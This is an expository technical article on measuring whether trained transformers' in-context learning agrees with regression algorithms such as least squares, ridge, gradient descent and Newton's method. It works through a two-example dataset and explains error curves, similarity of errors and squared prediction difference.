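# Measuring how closely a trained in-context learner agrees with a regression algorithm

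## What is compared when a model is said to implement a regression algorithm?

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to do a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. For example, a user can give a large language model a few French words with their English translations, then one more French word, and the model will translate it. This ability is hard to study with text because nobody can write down the best possible answer to a prompt or list the tasks the model was trained on. Many researchers therefore use linear regression, the problem of finding weights that turn a list of input numbers into an output number. Linear regression has several standard methods, all with exact formulas, so researchers can compare a model's answers with the answers each method gives.

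Researchers disagree about which regression algorithm trained in-context learners implement. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) argued for gradient descent in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued for Newton's method, a related method that converges faster, in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) rejected both least squares and gradient descent in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. The disagreement comes partly from differences in the models and data, and partly from the word "implements", which covers several claims that require different measurements.

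### How the model learns to fit

The usual set-up comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. A task is a weight vector w with d coordinates. They used d = 20 and drew each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They drew the inputs x1, x2, ... in the same way and computed each label as the dot product y = wᵀx. The model receives labelled pairs as context and has to predict the label of one further input, the query. Each new task has a new w and new inputs.

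Their model is a transformer, a neural network that passes a sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions. This one had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. Because no position has access to later ones, a single pass yields a prediction for x1 from no examples, for x2 from one example, and so on. Training lowers the average squared error over all these predictions:

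(1/(k+1)) · Σ (M(x1, y1, ..., xi, yi, xi+1) − yi+1)², summed over i = 0, ..., k and averaged over random tasks.

After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the right answer to the same query differs from task to task, and only the context carries information about which task it is. The fixed parameters therefore have to turn a set of examples into a prediction rule, as a fitting procedure does. Von Oswald and colleagues describe this as learning on two time scales, in which training changes the parameters slowly and each pass through the network adapts quickly to the examples.

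Garg and colleagues checked whether the model could instead store a list of weight vectors and pick whichever fits best. Their training run used 64 sequences in each of 500,000 steps, which gives 32 million weight vectors. Even the best of these would leave an expected error of about 0.2 on a new task, on a scale where always answering 0 scores 1, so a model with an error far below 0.2 must be doing something other than retrieval. Such a low error is possible because twenty noise-free examples in general position determine w exactly.

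Other studies use different setups. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, mostly used 8 dimensions and in some runs added noise to the labels. Von Oswald and colleagues drew 10-dimensional inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and scored only the final prediction. Fu and colleagues also included inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. The best predictor depends on how the weights and noise are distributed, while the input distribution determines which contexts the model is trained on.

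### A dataset small enough to work by hand

The example that runs through all the sections has two dimensions and two labelled inputs:

- x1 = (1, 0), with label y1 = 1
- x2 = (1, 1), with label y2 = 2

The true weights are (1, 1) and the labels contain no noise. The query is (0, 1), so its true label is 1. Let X be the matrix with rows x1 and x2, and let y be the vector (1, 2). The calculations below mostly use two products. The first is S = XᵀX, which has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the second is Xᵀy = x1 + 2·x2 = (3, 2).

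### The reference algorithms

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the context. When S has an inverse, they are

w = S⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here S⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so w = (3 − 2, −3 + 4) = (1, 1). OLS recovers the true weights and predicts 1.

With fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit the context exactly (the problem is underdetermined), and S has no inverse. OLS then means the shortest of those vectors, and the formula uses the pseudo-inverse S† in place of S⁻¹. Without the second example, every vector of the form (1, b) fits, the shortest is (1, 0), and the prediction for the query drops to 0. This case is important for the comparison because rules that fit the examples perfectly can still give different predictions for the query.

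Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on the squared length of w, which pulls the weights towards zero:

w = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix.

With λ = 1 the matrix S + I has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) and determinant 5, and its inverse has rows (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6). This gives w = (1.2 − 0.4, −0.6 + 1.2) = (0.8, 0.6) and a prediction of 0.6. As λ shrinks to zero, ridge approaches minimum-norm OLS, even in the underdetermined case.

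Gradient descent (GD) starts from w = 0 and repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With the loss averaged over the n examples and halved, (1/(2n))·‖Xw − y‖², a step of size η is

w_new = w − (η/n)·Xᵀ(Xw − y).

Starting from zero weights, the first step gives (η/n)·Xᵀy. With η = 1 and n = 2, this is half of (3, 2), or (1.5, 1), and the prediction is 1. The fitted labels are then 1.5 and 2.5, both too high by 0.5. Xᵀ(0.5, 0.5) is (1, 0.5), and the second step subtracts half of this, which leaves weights of (1, 0.75) and a prediction of 0.75. Later steps bring the weights back towards (1, 1). "Gradient descent" therefore refers to a family of predictors, one for each step size and number of steps, and anyone claiming that a model agrees with it has to specify both. The step size also depends on how the loss is defined. Akyürek and colleagues sum the squared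 errors without averaging or halving, so the step written here as η = 1 would be 0.25 in their notation.

In an underdetermined problem, GD started from zero approaches the same solution as OLS. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof. Each step adds a linear combination of the input vectors, so the weights never gain a component orthogonal to all of them. A perfect fit with such a component would have a larger norm than necessary.

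Newton's iteration, as Fu and colleagues use it, builds up the inverse of S by multiplication and subtraction alone. For a single number s the rule is m_new = 2m − s·m². To find 1/2, start from 0.4; the next values are 0.48 and 0.4992, and the relative error squares each time, from 0.2 to 0.04 to 0.0016. For matrices the rule has the same shape:

M_new = 2M − M·S·M, starting from M = αS, with weights w = M·Xᵀy.

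The iteration works for any positive α strictly below 2/‖SSᵀ‖, where ‖SSᵀ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of SSᵀ. Fu and colleagues give α = 2/‖SSᵀ‖, but at that value the first update sets the weights' component along the direction in which the inputs vary most to zero, and later updates never restore it. In the example, the limit is about 0.29. With α = 0.2, the starting weights are (1.6, 1), and one update gives (1, 0.64).

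Newton's iteration starts slowly and then overtakes GD. In the example, each GD step multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the error by 0.81, while each Newton update squares the fraction of that part that remains. GD is ahead after four rounds, but eight Newton updates cut that part to about a two-thousandth of its original size, which takes GD some 36 steps. The gap widens as the inputs vary more unevenly across directions. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S, the number of GD steps needed grows in proportion to κ, while the number of Newton updates grows only with its logarithm.

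The later sections use three of these results:

| Algorithm | Weights | Prediction for (0, 1) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| One GD step, η = 1 | (1.5, 1) | 1 | 1.5 |

Ordinary least squares and one step of gradient descent give the same prediction on the query (0, 1) even though their weights differ, so we need another query to tell them apart.

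### Why ridge regression is often the best possible answer

Training rewards low expected squared error, and the predictor with the lowest possible value, the Bayes-optimal predictor, is the average of the true answer over all tasks compatible with the context, weighted by their probability. For one common set-up it has a simple form. Suppose that the coordinates of w are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance τ², and that each label carries normal noise of variance σ². After the context, the probability density of w is proportional to

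exp(−‖y − Xw‖²/(2σ²) − ‖w‖²/(2τ²)).

This density is largest where ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)·‖w‖² is smallest, which is the ridge criterion with λ = σ²/τ². For a normal distribution the peak is also the mean, so ridge with this λ is Bayes-optimal. As the noise goes to zero, so does λ, and minimum-norm OLS becomes optimal.

Ridge with λ = 1 is therefore the right rule for tasks in which noise and weights have equal variance. A perfect learner for such tasks would answer 0.6 to the query, although the true value is 1, because it cannot tell from the context that these labels are noise-free.

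The result depends on how the weights are drawn. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula for weights drawn around any centre, with ridge as the special case where the centre is zero. If the centre were (1, 1), the same two examples with the same variances would give the weights (1, 1) and the prediction 1. A second exception is training on a limited set of weight vectors. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) compares the ridge predictor with a "memorizing" one, which assigns probability only to the training vectors. Suppose training used only (1, 1) and (1, −1), equally often, with noise of variance 1. The second vector misses the label y2 by 2, so the two vectors have probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, and the best prediction for the query is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Ridge would be the wrong comparison for such a model, however well it had learned its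 task.

### Same answers or same steps

In the weaker sense, a model implements an algorithm if the two give the same output for every context and query. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) adopt a definition of this kind in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* and call it "algorithmic equivalence", though it refers only to outputs. In the stronger sense, the model must also reach the output by the same steps, so that quantities such as the successive weight vectors of gradient descent appear somewhere inside the network in the right order.

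Cognitive science has had names for the two for decades. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, trace them to Zenon Pylyshyn, who called a match of outputs weak equivalence and reserved strong equivalence for systems that also share the algorithm and the basic operations it runs on. They find that strict standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers. For a transformer and a regression method it is less far-fetched, because single layers can carry out recognisable steps. The prediction after one GD step from zero is

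(η/n)·Σ yi·(xiᵀx),

a sum of the labels, each weighted by the inner product of its input with the query x. In the example this is ½·(1·0 + 2·1) = 1. Attention also forms weighted sums from inner products, and von Oswald and colleagues wrote down parameters with which one simplified attention layer performs exactly one GD step.

Such a construction proves that a transformer can run GD, but it doesn't show whether training leads to those parameters. Shen and colleagues object to treating it as evidence that training does. They add that language models learn from ordinary text, so a finding about a network trained only on regression sequences may not apply to them.

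Matching outputs cannot settle the stronger claim. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* states that whatever one procedure can compute, indefinitely many others can compute too, and that behaviour gives no ground for choosing among them. For example, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) treats fitting a straight line as finding a single slope, which a closed formula computes with one division and GD approaches through repeated small corrections. Hill and colleagues mention that least squares with random noise added to the inputs can produce the ridge solution. Noise of variance s² on every input coordinate raises the expected sum of squared errors by n·s²·‖w‖², so in the running example s² = ½ has the same effect as λ = 1, even though the procedure includes no penalty.

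The argument applies fully only when the outputs agree exactly on every input. An iterative method that stops early gives different answers from one that runs to convergence, as in the example with weights (1.5, 1). The experimenter can also read every intermediate value in a network, which is not possible with a human subject.

Each measure in the following sections bears on one of these two claims. The average error shows whether the model is as accurate as the algorithm, and the similarity of errors (SimE) shows whether they make errors on the same examples. The squared prediction difference (SPD) directly compares their predictions for the same queries. Implied weights summarise the model's predictions for one context as a weight vector, which can be compared with the algorithm's. Label sensitivity measures how much a prediction changes when one label in the context changes slightly.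 Tests under distribution shift check whether the model and the algorithm still agree on data unlike the training data. Predictions read from successive layers show whether the model approaches its final prediction the way an iterative algorithm does.

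## Are the model's errors as small as the algorithm's, and do they fall on the same examples?

The oldest way to compare an in-context learner with a regression algorithm is to plot their prediction errors against the number of examples in the context. Garg and colleagues published such a plot in 2022, and much of the later debate about which algorithm transformers implement starts from it.

### Error against the number of examples

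Garg and colleagues compared their transformer with three baselines on noise-free tasks in 20 dimensions: OLS, nearest neighbours and averaging. Nearest neighbours predicts the average label of the context inputs closest to the query. Averaging multiplies each input by its label and uses the mean of the products as its weight vector. This is identical to a single GD step with η = 1.

They divided all squared errors by 20, the expected squared size of a label. On this scale, the expected error of minimum-norm OLS falls in a straight line from 1 with no examples to 0 with 20. After t examples, with t below 20, OLS recovers the part of w that lies in the directions of the inputs seen so far and sets the rest to zero. The missing part has an expected squared length of 20 − t, which is also the expected squared error before the division, because the coordinates of a new query have variance 1.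 Averaging is far worse, with an expected error on the same scale of 21/t, which is 1.05 after 20 examples and still 0.53 after 40.

The transformer's error stayed close to the OLS line. It was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, far too low for the model to have been averaging. Multiplying by 20 again gives squared errors of 0.4 and 0.012, so the model was typically wrong by about 0.6 after 20 examples and about 0.1 after 40, on labels with a typical size of 4.5.

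### Equal errors from different predictions

Two predictors can have the same average error and still disagree on most queries. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives the weights (0.8, 0.6) on the running dataset, where the true weights are (1, 1). If the query coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is the squared distance between the two weight vectors, 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2. One GD step with η = 0.964 gives the weights (1.446, 0.964) and the same expected squared error. But for the query (1, 0), where the true label is 1, ridge predicts 0.8 and GD predicts 1.45. A GD step with η = 0.575 also has an error of 0.2, and its weights, (0.86, 0.57), are nearly the same as ridge's. Because all three predictors have the same average error, we cannot use it to tell which step size makes GD behave like ridge.

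Fu and colleagues found a case of this in an LSTM they trained alongside transformers. An LSTM is an older kind of sequence model that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. Its average error was about the same as that of five iterations of Newton's method. They then tested both on inputs that had already appeared in the context with their labels. The LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on early ones, whereas five iterations of Newton's method did equally well on both. They concluded that the LSTM runs a very different algorithm despite its similar error curve.

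There is an exception when the reference is the Bayes-optimal predictor. Call that predictor f* and any other predictor f. Then

E(f − y)² = E(f* − y)² + E(f − f*)².

The cross term vanishes because the errors of f* are uncorrelated with anything a predictor could compute from the context and the query. A predictor whose average error equals the minimum must therefore agree with f* almost everywhere on that distribution. OLS is optimal for noise-free tasks with normally distributed weights, so the comparison by Garg and colleagues is better evidence about the model's predictions than a comparison with, say, three GD steps would be. After ten examples, the expected squared error of OLS is 10. If a model's is 10.1, its predictions differ from those of OLS by 0.1 in mean square, but a gap of 0.1 is hard to see between two curves at a height of 10.

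### Linear and logarithmic axes

On a plot ten centimetres high with a vertical axis from 0 to 1, a squared error of 0.001 lies a tenth of a millimetre above zero, within the thickness of the line, and a reader will conclude that the model has reached the OLS solution. On a logarithmic axis, every factor of ten takes up the same distance. The exact OLS error after 20 noise-free examples is zero, which a logarithmic axis cannot display, but a computed answer contains rounding error. In single precision, the usual number format for training networks, the relative rounding error is about 10⁻⁷ and its square about 10⁻¹⁴. The model's error of 0.001 therefore appears eleven factors of ten above that of OLS, and the same data look like a failure to learn least squares.

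Hill and colleagues drew that conclusion from a gap of several orders of magnitude, which they found even on data like the training data.

Both plots are correct, but the number of orders of magnitude between the model's error and the algorithm's depends partly on the computer's numerical precision. In double precision the squared rounding error is near 10⁻³², so the gap grows from eleven orders of magnitude to about twenty-nine without any change in the model. It is more informative to report the model's own error and whether it keeps falling with more layers or longer training.

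How much a small remaining error matters depends on the claim. If the labels carry noise of variance σ², OLS makes errors even with more than 20 examples. For normally distributed inputs, its expected squared distance from the noise-free answer is σ²·d/(t − d − 1), or about 1.05σ² with d = 20 input dimensions and t = 40 examples. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.11 would therefore give OLS a squared error of about 0.012, the same as Garg and colleagues' transformer had on clean labels. A model with that error may be good enough for someone who wants predictions from noisy measurements. The claim that the model carries out the OLS computation is harder to defend, because OLS has no such error on clean data.

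### How precisely transformers solve least squares

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan et al., 2025) is the most detailed study of this remainder. It distinguishes statistical least squares, where a good estimate from limited or noisy data is enough, from numerical least squares, where the solution must be accurate to many digits. Scientific computing needs the numerical kind, which standard algorithms such as gradient descent provide. Gradient descent reaches the machine's rounding error if run long enough, and it works on a wide range of problems. Liu and colleagues tested transformers for both this precision and this generality.

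Each of their problems had 20 noise-free equations in 5 unknowns, so the data determined the answer completely. The model had to output the five weights instead of a label for a query. They trained transformers of increasing depth, up to 64 layers. If a network runs an iterative algorithm, its iterations need layers, so a deeper network should be able to run more of them and get closer to the solution.

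At first, the transformers' error fell faster with each added layer than gradient descent's error fell with each step, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' case for Newton's method. Then the gains faded, and 64 layers did hardly better than 32. The deepest models' mean squared error stopped falling at about 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller.

That floor is a thousand times lower than the one Liu, Grogan and colleagues reported in an earlier workshop version of the study, *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* The earlier plateau was at 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above GD. The drop between versions suggests that a better training procedure could lower the floor again.

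The second test changed the scale of the labels. Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with a fixed range of difficulty for GD (the largest singular value of the input matrix was always 5 and the smallest 1). They then tested it on problems that differed only in the scale of the true weights, and therefore of the labels. At ten times the training scale, the transformer's mean squared error was 10⁸ times higher, while the error of GD with a fixed number of steps stayed at the same order of magnitude.

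This second result is more damaging because it counts against all the reference algorithms. OLS, ridge with a fixed λ, and GD from zero with a fixed step size are all linear in the labels. If the labels in the running dataset change from (1, 2) to (10, 20), the weights change from (1, 1) to (10, 10) for OLS, from (0.8, 0.6) to (8, 6) for ridge, and from (1.5, 1) to (15, 10) for one GD step. Every error grows tenfold and every squared error a hundredfold. The transformer's result includes a further factor of a million that none of these algorithms can produce. At best, the model approximates one of them over the range of labels in its training data.

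The plateau alone is weaker evidence. A network that ran GD with slightly inaccurate arithmetic would also stop improving once the remaining error was as small as the inaccuracy of a step. Fu and colleagues suggest that late layers also make slow progress because reducing an already tiny error barely lowers the training loss. A floor of 10⁻⁸ therefore rules out an exact implementation but not an approximate one.

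### Where the lost precision comes from

Liu and colleagues looked for the source of the inaccuracy by breaking GD and Newton's method into three operations: copying values between positions, applying a fixed linear map, and multiplying pairs of numbers. They trained separate transformers on each. With two layers, the models learned copying and linear maps to an error of about 10⁻⁸. Multiplication was much harder, and models with eight layers only reached an error of 10⁻⁶. More attention heads and wider layers helped little.

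Liu and colleagues also proved that one layer of standard attention with a single head cannot exactly square every possible input. Standard attention uses a function called softmax to turn its scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the result is not a polynomial. The proof covers only exact squaring by one layer, so it does not rule out a good approximation by a deep network. It explains why von Oswald and colleagues could write down an exact GD step only for a simplified attention layer without the softmax.

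They next tested a gated convolutional network, which has multiplication built in. With parameters set by hand, it ran GD to an error of about 10⁻¹³, even with 100 layers. But when they used standard training on complete least squares problems, the same kind of network did no better than a transformer, and the largest versions did a hundred times worse. So the architecture cannot fully explain the errors.

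Training itself adds noise because each update uses a random batch of problems. Liu and colleagues found that at very low error, the gradients from different batches point in almost unrelated directions, so the updates largely cancel. They counteracted this by adjusting the learning rate according to how closely these gradients aligned and by averaging successive updates. They also gave the network an easier target, the gradient for a single GD step. Three-layer networks then learned that step with an error of about 10⁻¹³, and applying them repeatedly solved the least squares problems with an error of about 10⁻¹².

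The training method succeeded, but this gives little support to the claim that transformers discover GD unaided, since the researchers supplied the algorithm as the training target. A small error on familiar data also did not guarantee the right behaviour elsewhere. A network with simplified linear attention learned the GD step about as precisely as the convolutional network, but on larger targets its repeated steps moved away from the solution, while those of the convolutional network still converged. The networks could learn up to four GD steps at once, with an error of about 3·10⁻¹⁰, but beyond that training became unstable.

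### Similarity of errors

Error curves, on any scale, average away the individual examples. Fu and colleagues introduced a measure that keeps them, the similarity of errors (SimE). To compute it for two predictors A and B:

1. Draw a random task and a sequence of n + 1 labelled inputs.
2. Let each predictor answer for x2 after seeing one example, for x3 after seeing two, and so on up to the last input.
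3. Subtract the true labels, which gives each predictor a vector of n errors, e = (A(x2) − y2, ..., A(xn+1) − yn+1) for A and likewise for B.
4. Take the cosine similarity of the two vectors, that is, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.
5. Average this over many sequences.

Two predictors get a high score if they err in the same direction at the same positions and their large errors also coincide. The cosine ignores the length of the error vectors, so two predictors still score 1 if one's errors are all exactly twice the other's.

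The running dataset, with its query as the third input, makes a sequence short enough to check by hand. After one example, OLS has the weights (1, 0) and predicts 1 for x2 = (1, 1), an error of −1. After two, it predicts the query correctly, so its error vector is (−1, 0). Ridge with λ = 1 has the weights (0.5, 0) after one example and (0.8, 0.6) after two. Its errors are (−1.5, −0.4), and its cosine similarity with OLS is 1.5/1.55 = 0.97. One GD step with η = 1 gives the same weights as OLS after one example, (1, 0), but different weights after two, (1.5, 1). It still predicts this query correctly, so its error vector is also (−1, 0) and its similarity with OLS is 1. Averaging over many random sequences removes such coincidences.

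Fu and colleagues reported these scores for 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. Their comparison included online gradient descent, which updates its weights using one new example at a time and never returns to earlier ones.

| Reference algorithm | SimE with transformer | SimE with LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's method | 0.991 | 0.920 |
| Gradient descent | 0.957 | 0.916 |
| Online gradient descent | 0.806 | 0.954 |

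The ranking is plausible because the LSTM comes out closest to the online method, as expected from its better memory for recent examples. The absolute values are harder to interpret because the LSTM scores 0.920 for agreement with Newton's method, even though its errors are much larger than the transformer's and follow a different pattern.

A high score also doesn't identify a single algorithm. In the more detailed results, the transformer's final layer scores 0.994 with Newton's method after 21 iterations, 0.994 with conjugate gradient (a faster relative of GD) after 40 iterations, and 0.987 with plain GD after 1,250 steps. All three methods converge to OLS, so their errors become nearly the same if they run long enough. Fu and colleagues therefore base their argument for Newton's method on how the best match changes from layer to layer.

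### Why the early positions dominate

SimE depends little on accuracy after the twentieth example. With 20 dimensions, no noise and contexts of 1 to 40 examples, the expected squared error of OLS after t examples is 20 − t for t below 20 and zero from t = 20 on. These errors sum to 19 + 18 + ... + 1 = 190, and the first ten positions contribute 145 of that.

Now take a model that gives exactly the OLS predictions up to 19 examples but has a typical error of 0.1 at each of the 21 later positions. Its squared errors sum to 190 + 21·0.01 = 190.21. At the later positions the OLS errors are zero and add nothing to the dot product, which is therefore 190. The similarity is

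190/√(190 · 190.21) ≈ 0.999.

With a typical error of 1 at the later positions, the sum rises to 211 and the similarity is still about 0.95. After 20 examples, where OLS makes no error, this model's squared error is a hundred times the other model's, but their similarity scores differ by only 0.05.

By the same arithmetic, a model could have a SimE of 0.991 if it matched OLS early on and was then wrong by about 0.4 at every later position. Garg and colleagues' transformer was typically wrong by 0.6 after 20 examples and by 0.1 after 40. A model with a SimE of 0.991 can therefore still have a squared error that would look far larger than OLS's on a logarithmic axis.

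The early errors are large and similar across methods because the context does not yet contain enough information to determine w. After five examples, an expected 15 of the 20 units of squared length in w lie in directions orthogonal to every input so far. OLS cannot estimate this part of w, and neither can ridge or GD, whose weights are also combinations of the inputs seen so far. Even a crude method that halved every OLS prediction would have an expected squared error of 16.25 at this point, compared with 15 for OLS, and its errors would correlate with those of OLS at 0.96. Any method that uses the examples sensibly should therefore agree closely with OLS at these positions.

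Leaving out the early positions does not solve the problem. Beyond 20 noise-free examples, the OLS errors are either all zero, which leaves the cosine undefined, or rounding errors with no meaningful direction. Adding noise to the labels gives OLS real errors there, but measuring errors against those noisy labels inflates the similarity. For example, if the noise has variance 1 and two predictors deviate from the noise-free answer by unrelated amounts with a mean square of 0.01, both error vectors consist almost entirely of the same noise, and their cosine similarity is 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99. Measuring errors against the noise-free labels, which are available in a synthetic experiment, avoids this.

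A cleaner design fixes the number of examples and compares errors across tasks. *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (2026) does this for linear systems with 15 equations and 15 unknowns. It runs every method on the same test systems, subtracts each method's mean error, and correlates the remaining errors. It also splits separately trained transformers into two groups, averages the errors within each group, and correlates the two averages. This measures how closely transformers agree with one another, a baseline that SimE lacks. The transformers agreed with each other more than with GD or conjugate gradient, even when the number of iterations was matched to the model. Separately trained transformers therefore share a pattern of errors that neither algorithm reproduces. Correlation ignores the overall size of the errors, so an error curve has to accompany it.

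## Does the model give the same predictions as the algorithm?

Error curves and SimE both measure each predictor against the true labels. A more direct comparison leaves the labels out: give the model and the algorithm the same context and the same query, and subtract one answer from the other. Akyürek and colleagues call the average of the squared result the squared prediction difference (SPD). For two predictors A and B,

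SPD(A, B) = E[(A(D, x) − B(D, x))²],

where D is a random context, x is a new query, and E is the average over both.

On the running dataset, OLS predicts 1 for the query (0, 1) and ridge with λ = 1 predicts 0.6, so the squared difference is 0.16. For the query (1, 0), it is 0.04. Averaged over standard normal queries, the squared difference equals the squared distance between the two weight vectors, which is 0.2.

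| Pair | Query (0, 1) | Query (1, 0) | Average over queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS and ridge, λ = 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| OLS and one GD step, η = 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ridge and one GD step | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

For a query (a, b), the OLS and GD-step predictions differ by 0.5a, so they are equal at (0, 1) but differ at almost any other query.

SPD grows with the dimension d, so Akyürek and colleagues divide it by d, as Garg and colleagues did with squared errors. After this division, a value of 0.01 means that the two predictors' outputs typically differ by a tenth of the typical size of a label.

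SPD also avoids SimE's weakness at early positions, because subtracting one method's predictions from another's cancels the large errors that all methods share there. The crude method that halves every OLS prediction had a correlation of 0.96 with OLS after five examples in 20 dimensions, but its SPD from OLS is 1.25, a quarter of the mean square of the OLS predictions.

### Agreement with least squares on clean labels

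Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on noise-free tasks in 8 dimensions, with 40 examples per sequence and 500,000 training steps. They searched over model sizes, and the lowest validation loss came from a model with 16 layers, 4 attention heads and internal vectors of 512 numbers. They compared its predictions with those of OLS and several rivals:

- nearest neighbours, which averages the labels of the three closest inputs, either equally or weighted by closeness;
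- one GD step on all the examples together;
- one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which takes a separate step for each example in turn;
- ridge regression with a positive λ.

The normalised SPD between the transformer and OLS was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The transformer's predictions were considerably further from those of the other algorithms, especially nearest neighbours.

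Agreement is most informative with fewer than eight examples, when many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly but can give different predictions. Akyürek and colleagues' transformer reliably gave the predictions of the shortest weight vector that fits. Once noise-free examples determine w, every linear rule that fits them makes the same predictions.

Ridge does not fit the examples perfectly, but with enough clean data it also comes very close to OLS. After 40 examples in 8 dimensions, the normalised SPD between OLS and ridge with λ = 1 is only about 0.001, so a model within 0.01 of OLS could be equally close to either. The SPD is about 0.003 after a single example and peaks at just under 0.2 at around eight examples. Ridge shrinks the OLS weights along each direction by the fraction λ/(s + λ), where s is the summed squared size of the inputs in that direction. Eight random inputs in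 eight dimensions usually leave some direction with very little data, so ridge shrinks the weights there heavily.

The threshold of 0.01 is also looser than it looks at the start of a sequence. OLS predictions are small after one example, so a model that always answered 0 would have a normalised SPD of only 0.125 from OLS. At that position, a model with a normalised SPD of 0.01 would typically differ from OLS by 28% of the size of an OLS prediction.

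### Agreement with ridge regression on noisy labels

In a second experiment, Akyürek and colleagues added noise of variance σ² to the labels and drew the coordinates of w with variance τ². For several combinations of σ² and τ², they compared the trained model with ridge predictors with different values of λ, averaging the SPD over the underdetermined region. In every setting, the closest ridge predictor was the Bayes-optimal one, with λ = σ²/τ².

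The running dataset illustrates how to choose λ using SPD. Suppose a model's predictions for this context correspond to the weights (0.83, 0.63). The average squared difference between its predictions and those of ridge regression is 0.002 for λ = 1, 0.016 for λ = 0.5 and 0.068 for λ = 2, so λ = 1 fits best.

Successful training alone would produce this result, whatever the network computes internally, so the result doesn't show that the transformer runs ridge regression and tunes the penalty to the noise.

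### SPD from the best predictor is excess loss

The reason is the identity that already linked average errors to the Bayes-optimal predictor f\*. Its last term is an SPD, so for any model M

expected squared error of M = expected squared error of f\* + SPD(M, f\*).

In the running dataset, if noise and weights both have variance 1, f\* is ridge with λ = 1. After the two examples, the remaining uncertainty in w has covariance matrix (S + I)⁻¹, whose rows are (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6). For standard normal queries, the error of the best predictor is the trace of this matrix, which is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) derives the trace formula for a more general setting.

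| Predictor | SPD from f\* | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OLS | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| One GD step, η = 1 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 2 |

These errors are relative to the noise-free label. Noise in the query's label would add 1 to every error and leave the differences unchanged.

The identity is a standard result in statistics, and it holds for any bounded predictor, not only transformers. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, state it for in-context learning and call SPD(M, f\*) the "Bayes Gap" and the remaining error the "Posterior Variance". *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) concludes from this that any in-context learner should be judged by its Bayes Gap.

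When the reference is Bayes-optimal on the test distribution, SPD is the model's loss minus the lowest possible loss. Both of Akyürek and colleagues' experiments meet this condition. Ridge with λ = σ²/τ² is optimal for their noisy tasks, and its limit as the noise goes to zero, minimum-norm OLS, is optimal for their clean ones. They point out this limit, and Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, also interpret the match with minimum-norm OLS as agreement with the Bayes-optimal prediction. A normalised SPD below 0.01 therefore means that the model's normalised error was within 0.01 of the minimum. This shows that training succeeded, which was not guaranteed, but it adds no separate evidence about the algorithm.

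The match between λ and the noise level has the same explanation. On the running dataset, the SPD between the ridge predictors with λ = 1 and λ = 0.5 is 0.028. By the triangle inequality, any model with an SPD below 0.007 from the λ = 1 predictor is closer to it than to the λ = 0.5 predictor. If training brings the loss close enough to its minimum at every noise level, the best-fitting λ has to follow σ²/τ².

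Panwar and colleagues tested a case in which the best predictor is neither ridge nor OLS. Their tasks had 10 dimensions. The first weight was 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the other nine came from a standard normal distribution. The optimal prediction is an average of two predictions, one for each value of the first weight, and the more probable value counts for more as examples accumulate. The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of this optimal predictor, and the identity implies that the predictions nearly matched as well. Trained transformers thus seem to approach the best predictor for their training tasks, and they agree with ridge when ridge is the best.

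### Measuring a small excess

Even as a measure of excess loss, SPD is more precise than the difference between two error curves. In the earlier example, the model has a squared error of 10.1 and OLS, the best possible predictor, has 10. If the model's differences from OLS are roughly normal, then on 1,000 test tasks the difference between the two average errors has a standard error of about 0.06, more than half the gap. The SPD of 0.1 has a standard error of only about 0.004, because it excludes the large errors that both predictors share.

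Wakayama and Suzuki trained a 12-layer transformer on a mixture of linear tasks and tasks with a nonlinear function of the inputs. They then computed the squared difference between its predictions and the optimal ones on 1,000 test prompts. After training on 12.8 million prompts, the average squared difference was below 0.01. In smaller training runs, it generally fell as they used more or longer prompts.

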